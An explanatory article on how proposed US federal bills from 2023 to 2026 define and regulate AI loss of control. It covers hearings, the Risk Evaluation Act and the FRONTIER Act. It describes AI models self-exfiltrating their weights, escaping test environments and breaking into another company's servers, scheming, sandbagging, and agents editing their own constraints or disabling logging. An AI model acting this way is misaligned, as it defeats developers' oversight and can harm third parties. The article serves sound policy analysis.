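# Loss-of-control provisions in proposed US federal frontier AI legislation, 2023 to 2026

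## What the proposals are and how a federal bill becomes law

A loss-of-control provision is a clause in a bill or statute that requires someone to test for, report, reduce or stop behavior by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is outside its developer's or operator's control or works against it. Members of Congress proposed such provisions between 2023 and 2026 as they drafted rules for the most capable AI models. An early example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (the Risk Evaluation Act), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms," and it would require the Department of Energy to test advanced systems for the likelihood of such incidents. No bill containing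 a loss-of-control provision had become federal law by early December 2026.

### Misuse and the model's own conduct

Misuse risk usually means the danger that someone will use a model to cause harm, such as by getting a chatbot's help to make a nerve agent. If a model breaks out of the closed environment where its developer is testing it and attacks another company's servers, it has done something nobody requested, and that danger is usually called loss of control.

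Some bills put both dangers into a single definition. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also follow one of three routes:

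- the model provides help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons route describes misuse, the evasion route describes the model's own conduct, and the route through unsupervised crime can describe either. A thief who tells an AI agent to steal from a bank and then leaves it unsupervised has misused it, but the theft would also be conduct without meaningful oversight.

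The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters when drafting a statute because the remedies differ. Developers guard against misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, screening customers and protecting the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) from theft. Those measures do little when the danger comes from the model itself, where tests for deception, secure containment, monitoring and a reliable way to shut the system down matter more. Customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but a developer can lose control of a model during testing or while its own staff are using it, so a rule that applies only at public release would miss part of the problem. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require large developers to send the government summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

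By autumn 2026, lawmakers and campaigners were citing actual incidents. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations sent Senate leaders a letter that cited "AI models escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes" (ARI, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had called for new language in the bill on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026).

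### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Most of these proposals would apply only to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because a statute needs a more precise test than "most capable," the bills usually rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both the Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations.

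Some arithmetic gives a sense of the scale. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of the Nvidia H100 processors that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Thirty thousand such chips running flat out would need about 39 days. Engineers can also estimate the total before training starts. For the standard type of language model, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data:

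compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one trillion parameters, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, therefore lands almost exactly on the threshold.

Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for capability mainly because they can measure it and because the two have tended to rise together. From 2020 onward, researchers found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall fairly regularly as developers add compute. Broader abilities have also tended to improve, though less predictably. A developer knows its compute budget in advance, so it can tell before training a model whether the law will apply. A test of dangerous abilities, by contrast, requires a finished or nearly finished model and agreement on what to test. The cost of training above the threshold also keeps universities and small firms outside the rules. The 10^26 figure entered US policy through President Biden's October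 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to trigger reporting duties. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later bills kept the figure.

The training threshold remains a rough measure. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training, and a model can also gain ability from extra computing at the time of use, which the threshold does not count. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) toward the total. It also lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold in light of gains in efficiency, but not lower it. Raising it would help if cheaper computing put harmless models above the threshold, but the Under Secretary could not respond in the same way if better methods produced dangerous models below it. The Risk Evaluation Act would allow the Secretary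 of Energy to propose a broader or narrower definition, which would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

The FRONTIER Act assigns duties to developers based on their revenue and AI spending as well as compute. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with Obernolte, describes two higher tiers, both measured over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has gross revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Developers in each higher tier have the duties of the tiers below it, plus additional ones.

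### From framework to statute

Several of the proposals were frameworks, outlines or discussion drafts rather than bills. A framework or outline describes what its sponsors want in ordinary prose and has no legal force. Senators issued two on advanced AI in 2023 and 2024, and in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released another on "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A discussion draft contains proposed statutory language, which its sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, was a discussion draft. It ran to 269 pages, as Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Besides rules for frontier models, it covered subjects such as AI literacy and international standards,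 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The process formally starts when a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill and it receives a number. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill took up the frontier-model core of the larger draft seven weeks after that draft's release. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called this fast for Congress on any subject.

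The chamber then refers the bill to the committee responsible for its subject. The Risk Evaluation Act went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee may hold hearings and, if its chair is willing, a markup, where members propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup, so cosponsors press for one. In August 2026, for example, Subramanyam was seeking a September markup for the FRONTIER Act, Kelley reported.

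Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote, because the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but Senate rules let senators prolong debate indefinitely unless three-fifths of the chamber, normally 60 of 100, vote to end it. Republicans held fewer than 60 seats in 2025 and 2026, so an ordinary AI bill also needed Democratic votes. Discussing a possible AI markup in September, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Roll Call, "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending measures, avoids the 60-vote requirement,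 but any senator can challenge provisions that have no more than an incidental effect on the budget.

Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Sponsors who cannot get a floor vote for their own bill often try to attach it to a must-pass bill, such as a government funding bill or the annual defense authorization act. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one such attempt. This route saves time, but House and Senate negotiators can drop an addition late in the process, often with little public debate.

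All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. When a Congress ends, every bill that has not become law lapses, including any that one chamber has already passed. To revive a bill, a sponsor must introduce it again under a new number and start over in committee. Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got an AI accountability bill through committee in the previous Congress and were still working on its successor in September 2026, as Roll Call reported. The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, so bills still pending in early December had about four weeks left.

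Congress can pass AI legislation. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list last updated in June, includes one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It covers sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and does not address control over frontier models.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. This is called preemption. Congress can set a floor, which is a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed.

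The FRONTIER Act would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. If a state wanted reports within 24 hours, it could enforce that deadline under a federal floor but not under a ceiling. The act is close to a ceiling on the subjects it covers. According to the summary from Trahan's office, states could not impose new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. They would keep their generally applicable laws and could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. The earlier draft's preemption of state laws on the development of AI models would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

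Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer chose the opposite approach. Jacobs said their planned SAFE AI Act would be "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### The main proposals

The table lists the main proposals by date. For the Lieu–Moran bill, it uses the date of the report describing the bill. Two sponsors are named Moran. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas backed the 2024 framework, and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas sponsors the shutdown bill.

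| Proposal and date | Sponsors | Type of document | Loss of control named? | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, September 2023 | Sens. Blumenthal (D-CT), Hawley (R-MO) | Framework | No | Obtain a license from an independent oversight body | Not law; a framework only |
| Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks, April 2024 | Sens. Romney (R-UT), Reed (D-RI), Jerry Moran (R-KS), King (I-ME) | Framework | No; weapons and cyber misuse | Accept federal oversight of frontier models before release | Led to the bill in the next row |
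| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), December 2024 | The same four, with Sen. Hassan (D-NH) | Introduced bill | No; weapons and cyber misuse | Submit frontier models to a new review office in the Commerce Department | Lapsed January 3, 2025 |
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), September 29, 2025 | Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced bill | Yes, with a definition | Take part in Energy Department testing or face fines of at least $1 million a day | Pending in the Senate; not law |
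| Great American AI Act, June 4, 2026 | Reps. Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA) | Discussion draft | Yes | Report on frontier models and undergo outside audits | Not law; frontier rules carried into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 23, 2026 | Rep. Obernolte, with Rep. Trahan and four other original cosponsors | Introduced bill | Yes, as a reportable incident | Publish safety plans, undergo audits and report serious incidents, with duties rising by size | Pending in the House; no floor vote as of September 17 |
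| Lieu–Moran shutdown bill, described September 15, 2026 | Reps. Lieu (D-CA), Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) | Bill | Implied by its "kill switch" | Build in a kill switch and obey Homeland Security shutdown orders | Not law; no floor vote as of September 15 |
| SAFE AI Act, November 19, 2026 | Reps. Jacobs (D-CA), Maloy (R-UT), Beyer (D-VA) | Outline | Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments" | Maintain safety frameworks and report incidents | Bill text still to come as of November 19 |

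## Which risks the Senate frameworks of 2023 and 2024 named

At hearings in 2023, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law heard a proposal to test AI models for the ability to escape. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican, and more than two years later they wrote such tests into a bill. The frameworks and bills that senators wrote in the year and a half after the hearings mostly dealt with other dangers, such as harm to consumers or people using AI to make biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons.

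### The May 2023 hearing

At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three rules they would adopt. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before deployment, and independent experts to audit the results. As an example, he suggested testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild." A model that self-exfiltrates copies its own weights out of its developer's computers.

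Altman's plan called for testing whether models could escape, but did not use that ability to decide who needed a license. When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which abilities should bring a model under the licensing rules, Altman mentioned manipulating people's behavior or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. He thought a compute threshold would be easier to write than a list of abilities, though less accurate, and might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for AI approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across most kinds of thinking. He did not think the models of 2023 called for it.

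The other two witnesses disagreed about the need for an agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. "These systems are within our control today," she said. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before mass release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and an agency that could recall a product afterward. Late in the hearing, he said the panel had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk."

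The senators asked mainly about jobs, elections, copyright, privacy and lawsuits. Blumenthal read aloud Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear. Toward the end of the hearing, Hawley listed the harms he had noted as lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinion, and damage to elections. He doubted that an agency would help, because regulated industries usually end up controlling their regulators. He preferred to let injured people sue.

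### The July 2023 hearing

Blumenthal put much more weight on loss of control when the subcommittee met again on July 25. He said in his opening statement that the image of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" had caught his constituents' attention. He had come to favor an agency that would also pay for research into countermeasures. He wanted the agency to prepare for, among other scenarios, an AI "programmed to resist any turning off," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the hearing.

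Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, listed "loss of control of superhuman AIs" among the future risks. He said severe harm could come from malicious people directing an AI system toward harmful goals, or from a system developing strategies "misaligned with our values and norms" without anyone intending it. He asked for licensing, independent audits and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. Because he expected some developers to ignore any rules, he also asked for research on defenses against rogue AI. He told Blumenthal that good regulation might make a rogue system less likely by "maybe a factor of 100," a rough personal estimate.

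The most specific proposal came from Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had spent a decade studying how to keep control over machines more capable than people. He called for a kill switch that someone would have to activate "if systems break into other computers or replicate themselves." The rule would not require proof that the system had hurt anyone or helped with a weapon. Russell also wanted the government to force systems that broke the rules off the market until their makers could show that the violation would not recur. By the figures he had seen, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI startups, far more than any agency could spend on safety research. He argued that the prospect of losing a product would push the companies to spend some of that money on understanding their own systems.

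Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, divided the risks by when he expected them. His long-term category covered models that "might threaten humanity as they become truly autonomous," but most of his opening statement was about biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. He said that existing tools could supply some of the knowledge such people lacked, incompletely and unreliably, and that in two to three years they might supply all of it. He expected truly autonomous models to take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Amodei thought one testing program could grow to cover everything from misinformation to "autonomous replication." The 2024 framework adopted his first priority, help with weapons, but left out autonomous replication.

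Blumenthal then asked about shutdown and incident reporting, both of which would matter if a model escaped. He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested their models for self-replication, and asked whether the law should require "safety brakes," a term he credited to Microsoft, so that people could shut a system down. Amodei agreed, because a model might pass its tests and still be dangerous. Blumenthal also observed that AI companies had no duty to report an alarming incident and nowhere to report it. All three witnesses supported a reporting requirement, and Russell added that the government would need such reports before it could order a recall.

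### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley released a one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and "adverse incident reporting." The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of significant incidents. Hawley had objected in May to industry influence over agencies, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would limit that influence over the body's staff.

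The framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published would let the oversight body hold companies liable, and let private citizens sue them, when their systems "breach privacy, violate civil rights, or otherwise cause cognizable harms." It also called on Congress to make clear that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. Other provisions covered export controls, disclosure of training data, labels on deepfakes and limits on generative AI for children.

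The framework does not name a model's own conduct as a risk. The closest it comes to mentioning biological, chemical or nuclear weapons is a general section on national security, which concerns keeping advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. It uses the phrase "safety brakes" to mean telling people when AI is making decisions about them and giving them a right to human review. In July, Blumenthal had used the phrase for the power to terminate a system that was getting out of hand. Under the framework's version, a loan applicant could ask a person to reconsider an AI's refusal, but the clause does not address a model that resists shutdown.

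Blumenthal and Hawley gave no reason in the framework for leaving out loss of control. Hawley had opened the July hearing by listing workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, and the framework follows that list fairly closely. The senators may also have assumed that broad terms such as "risk management" and "adverse incident" would cover loss of control. If so, they left that decision to an agency that did not yet exist. Their later Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require tests for "weaponization and loss-of-control risks," as MacKenzie reported in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* for Americans for Responsible Innovation.

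### The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a much narrower framework. Senator Reed's office called it the first congressional framework to deal "exclusively" with extreme risks from future models, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The four addressed it to another group of four senators, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, who were preparing a general plan for AI legislation.

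The framework would apply to models that met two conditions. Developers had to have trained them with more than 10^26 operations, and the models had to be either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The government would then have a role at three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would vet their customers and report big purchases.
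- **Development.** A developer would notify the oversight body before training began, build in safeguards, and meet cybersecurity standards so that nobody could steal the model or leak it early.
- **Release.** The developer would need a license, and the riskier the model, the fewer people could have access to it. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, and a riskier one for vetted customers only.

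The senators offered four choices for the oversight body. Congress could create an interagency committee, modeled on the one that reviews foreign investment in American companies. It could use the Commerce Department, which has a standards institute and an export-control bureau, or the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets. It could also create a new agency. Whichever Congress picked, the senators wanted it staffed with weapons and cybersecurity specialists as well as AI scientists.

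The 2024 Senate framework would require developers to guard against "four extreme risks – the development of biological, chemical, cyber, or nuclear weapons" (U.S. Senate, 2024). Loss of control is not among them, and the licensing evaluation would "only consider" whether a model had sufficient safeguards against those four. The accompanying letter opens with a list of other concerns, from disinformation and bias to the future of work, which also omits loss of control.

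The senators wrote that their framework was meant to start a discussion and to complement proposals about other AI risks, not replace them. They explained their focus on weapons by citing warnings about AI in the hands of "bad actors" from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national laboratory scientists and the FBI director. Several research groups had also tested how far chatbots could help with a biological attack, and one study had obtained instructions for a dirty bomb from a language model, though much of the information was already online. This evidence was useful for a bill that needed votes from both parties. The evidence on loss of control was thinner in early 2024, with expert testimony but few real incidents to cite.

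The senators left loss of control off their list of risks, although some of their own sources included it. They borrowed their compute threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order and praised its focus on weapons and cyber risks. The order defined the most dangerous models by three kinds of ability, and the third was "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." The senators also quoted a British government report on how frontier AI could help attackers, and that report had a separate section on loss of control.

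The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about uncontrollable AI, objected a month later. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators for taking on extreme risks but urged them to add the difficulty of controlling increasingly capable autonomous systems. MIRI argued that such systems could cause a catastrophe even when their users meant well, a risk that the framework's list left out because it was organized around bad actors. In its full comments, MIRI (2024) called the chance of an existential risk to humanity "significant" unless developers took extreme care.

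### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Romney, Reed, Moran and King, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, turned the framework into a bill in December 2024. They chose the Department of Commerce from the four options for an oversight body. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there and covered advanced chips and rented cloud computing as well as frontier models. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the bill would have prohibited companies from deploying models that posed too great a risk.

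Senator Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described a 90-day window in which an under secretary would review a model's safeguards, with "a presumption of approval." This presumption favored developers, because the government would have needed a reason to stop a release and developers would not have had to prove that their models were safe. Developers who broke the rules would have faced penalties.

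The sponsors added only radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs, to the original four risks. Senator King's office said in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) that the bill's purpose was to guard against "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and cyber threats." Hassan's office used the same five categories for the safety tests and the 90-day review. Neither office mentioned a model evading control.

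At least one supporter read the bill more broadly. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, wrote that it would guard against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because the sponsors' list specifies the weapon but not who makes it. Blumenthal had worried in July 2023 about an AI that might "on its own, develop a pandemic virus." Safeguards that keep a model from designing viruses for terrorists could also stop it from designing one unprompted. But a misaligned model would not trigger the review the sponsors described unless its actions involved one of the five categories on their list.

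### Other proposals in the same Congress

Senators Thune and Klobuchar introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act* in November 2023. It would have regulated AI according to its uses, as Montgomery had recommended. "High-impact" systems were those built to make decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, credit or health care, and companies deploying them would have had to file transparency reports. "Critical-impact" systems included those that directly managed critical infrastructure or that were used in criminal justice in ways that put safety or constitutional rights at significant risk. Companies would have had to assess the risks of these systems and certify that the systems met federal standards.

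The second category could have covered a malfunctioning AI that ran part of the power grid, whatever caused the malfunction. A general-purpose model still in its developer's laboratory would have fallen outside it, however dangerously the model behaved, because nobody had yet put it to one of the listed uses. Thune and Klobuchar's bill had no category for a model acting outside its operator's control.

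Schumer and his colleagues Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young published their own plan in May 2024, a month after receiving the Romney letter. They had held nine closed forums with outside experts the previous autumn, including one titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." Their roadmap made requests to Senate committees and had no legal force. On extreme risk, the senators asked committees to determine when the government should require testing before a model's release. They also asked for a better definition of AGI, an estimate of its likelihood and dangers, and a policy based on the answers. This came closer to Bengio's and Russell's concerns than the Romney framework did, but the senators were only asking for further study.

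The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* dealt with a different kind of control, that of humans over nuclear weapons. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced it in April 2023, a few weeks before Altman testified. It would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, without "meaningful human control." In July, Russell asked for a similar ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, particularly with nuclear weapons.

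The sponsors wanted to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands, and their rule applied to the government, not to AI developers. For example, the government would have broken the law by building an AI system authorized to fire nuclear missiles when radar shows an attack. If that system fired exactly as instructed, it would not have escaped anyone's control in the sense of the later bills. The law would not have covered a chatbot that escaped from a company's data center.

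### One escape under each proposal

To compare the frameworks, suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. During testing before release, the model uses the company's own cloud account to copy its weights to a rented server outside the company and starts running there. Nobody told it to do this. It has not broken into another computer, helped with a weapon or damaged anything.

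| Proposal | Would required tests look for self-copying? | What would follow the escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's proposal, May 2023 | Yes, before deployment | The agency could revoke the company's license |
| Russell's rules, July 2023 | He specified no test for it | Someone would have to use the kill switch |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Only if the oversight body chose to include it | A report, if the event counted as an "adverse incident" |
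| Thune–Klobuchar bill, November 2023 | No | Nothing; the model is not yet in a listed use |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | No | Possibly action for a breach of security standards |
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | No; it imposed no duties | Nothing |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | No, on its sponsors' description | Possibly penalties for a breach of security standards |
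| Nuclear launch bill, April 2023 | No | Nothing; no nuclear weapon is involved |

Russell's rule fits the case best because he wrote it about the behavior itself. But a switch that shuts down the company's copy may not reach the one on the rented server. Altman's test might have revealed the danger in time, but he described it as a condition of deployment, and here the model leaves during testing. The company would have needed to contain the model securely before it could safely test whether the model would try to leave.

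The Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not define "adverse incident", and its response to the escape would have depended almost entirely on how the oversight body read that term. A body worried about autonomous models could have treated the escape as an adverse incident, demanded a report and sent auditors. A more cautious one might have decided that an incident was not adverse until someone suffered harm. The company's lawyers would have had good reason to argue for the second reading, because the framework would have put significant incidents in a public database. Liability would have added little at first, since the model had not invaded anyone's privacy or cost anyone money, and it is hard to see who could have sued.

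The Romney framework could have helped prevent a model from copying itself to outside servers, though its sponsors probably did not have that in mind. They wanted cybersecurity standards to stop thieves from taking a model's weights, and some of the same precautions, such as limits on how much data can leave a server, would also hinder a model trying to send out its own weights. A regulator might have treated such an escape as a leak. But a company can defend well against outsiders and still give a model under test a working cloud login, which standards written to stop thieves might not forbid. The rules for cloud providers would probably have missed the escaped copy too, because the senators aimed them at the very large amounts of computing that developers use for training, and running one copy of a finished model takes far less.

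If the model had instead broken into another company's server, reviewers could have demanded stronger safeguards under the sponsors' cyber category, because an ability to find and exploit security flaws is a plausible sign that a model could help build a cyberweapon. But they would have been responding to the hacking, not to the model acting against its developer's wishes. In the original case, with no break-in, the company could have recovered the rented server, deleted the copy and applied for its license under the April framework. Evaluators limited to the four weapons risks would have had no grounds to refuse the license because of the escape. The senators planned for such gaps by asking the oversight body to report to Congress on "unforeseen challenges and new risks," but Congress would then have had to pass another law to address them.

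## How the bills define loss of control

In the summer of 2026, three bills before Congress used the phrase "loss of control." The Risk Evaluation Act defines it so broadly that a chatbot's formatting mistake could qualify. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report it but does not define it. The Lieu–Moran shutdown bill defines it in terms of goals that a developer or operator did not intend, and excludes anything that happens during structured testing. All three wordings can be tested against a real incident from that July, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

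### The Risk Evaluation Act's seven clauses

As Hawley introduced it in the U.S. Senate, the Risk Evaluation Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
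- pursues goals other than those its designers or operators intended;
- "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms";
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity."

Behavior counts as loss of control if it meets any one clause of the definition, and only the last clause mentions harm. The definition applies to any AI "model, program, or tool," including a spam filter. The threshold of 10^26 operations determines which systems the Energy Department would test, but it is not part of this definition.

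An ordinary software error could satisfy the clauses on instructions, rules and scope. If a bank tells its customer-service chatbot to discuss only the bank's accounts and a customer gets a recipe out of it, the chatbot has disobeyed an instruction, broken a rule and left its intended scope without endangering the public. Good behavior can also qualify, such as when a business tells a model to write malware and the model refuses, as its developer trained it to. The refusal is contrary to an operator's instruction. The act refers to "designers or operators" throughout and has no rule for cases where the two disagree.

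The clauses on altering safety constraints and subverting oversight describe resistance to control. A coding agent that edits the list of commands it may run has altered a constraint, and one that switches off the logging of its own activity has subverted oversight. The word "subverts" suggests a deliberate act, so a bug that switches off the logs may not qualify.

The goals clause describes behavior somewhere between error and resistance. For example, a model that learns to flatter customers because flattery earns high ratings is pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, but it may still stop when told to.

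### Scheming, adverse incidents and superintelligence

The Risk Evaluation Act treats deception separately, under the term "scheming behavior." It defines this as behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Deception implies a purpose, so the definition covers a model that deliberately fails a chemistry test to look harmless, but not one that fails because it knows little chemistry. Researchers call such deliberate failure sandbagging. Both models may get the same score, so evaluators have to look for other evidence, such as a plan in the model's written reasoning.

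The definition of scheming overlaps with the loss-of-control clause on oversight, but scheming includes failed attempts, whereas the clause's word "subverts" presumably covers only successful ones.

Both terms fall under a broader one, "adverse AI incident," which the Energy Department's testing program would try to predict. An adverse incident can also involve a risk that foreign adversaries or terrorists will use AI as a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, or a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." Attempts at any of these also count, so a model that tries and fails to leave its test environment has caused an adverse incident. This is useful because any escape attempt in a well-run test should fail. The attempts clause fits accidents badly because they are unintentional.

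The act defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics:

- it can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it can potentially rewrite or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and so create grave new dangers for people.

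A system that only matches people at most tasks could meet this definition, although writers on AI usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far better than people at almost everything. The threshold is closer to what Altman called AGI in 2023. The definition also requires potential loss of control, so a system that outperformed every human scientist but had no means of changing itself would not qualify. Because the self-modification clause contains the words "potentially" and "plausibly," the department could call a system superintelligent even if it had not escaped oversight.

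### The FRONTIER Act's undefined term

The FRONTIER Act, in the text that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers would have to report:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorized modification or exfiltration;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- "loss of control of such model";
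- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The deception clause also requires that the deception occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." The loss-of-control clause has no conditions or explanation, and loss of control is not among the bill's 22 numbered definitions.

The bill covers stolen weights in a separate clause, so loss of control must mean something other than theft. It apparently requires no deaths or damage either, because the clause on materialized risk already covers those. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four triggers require no harm.

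The term also seems to cover models that a developer has not released. The bill's section on state law refers to "loss of control over a deployed model," but the incident definition omits "deployed," and courts often assume that such differences in wording are intentional. Developers would also have to report whether an incident involved internal use, which would make little sense if only released models counted.

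It is unclear from these clues how much control a developer must lose, or for how long. Loss of control might or might not include a model that ignores a stop command for ten seconds before obeying, or one that runs for a weekend on a server where it should not be while its developer could switch it off at any time.

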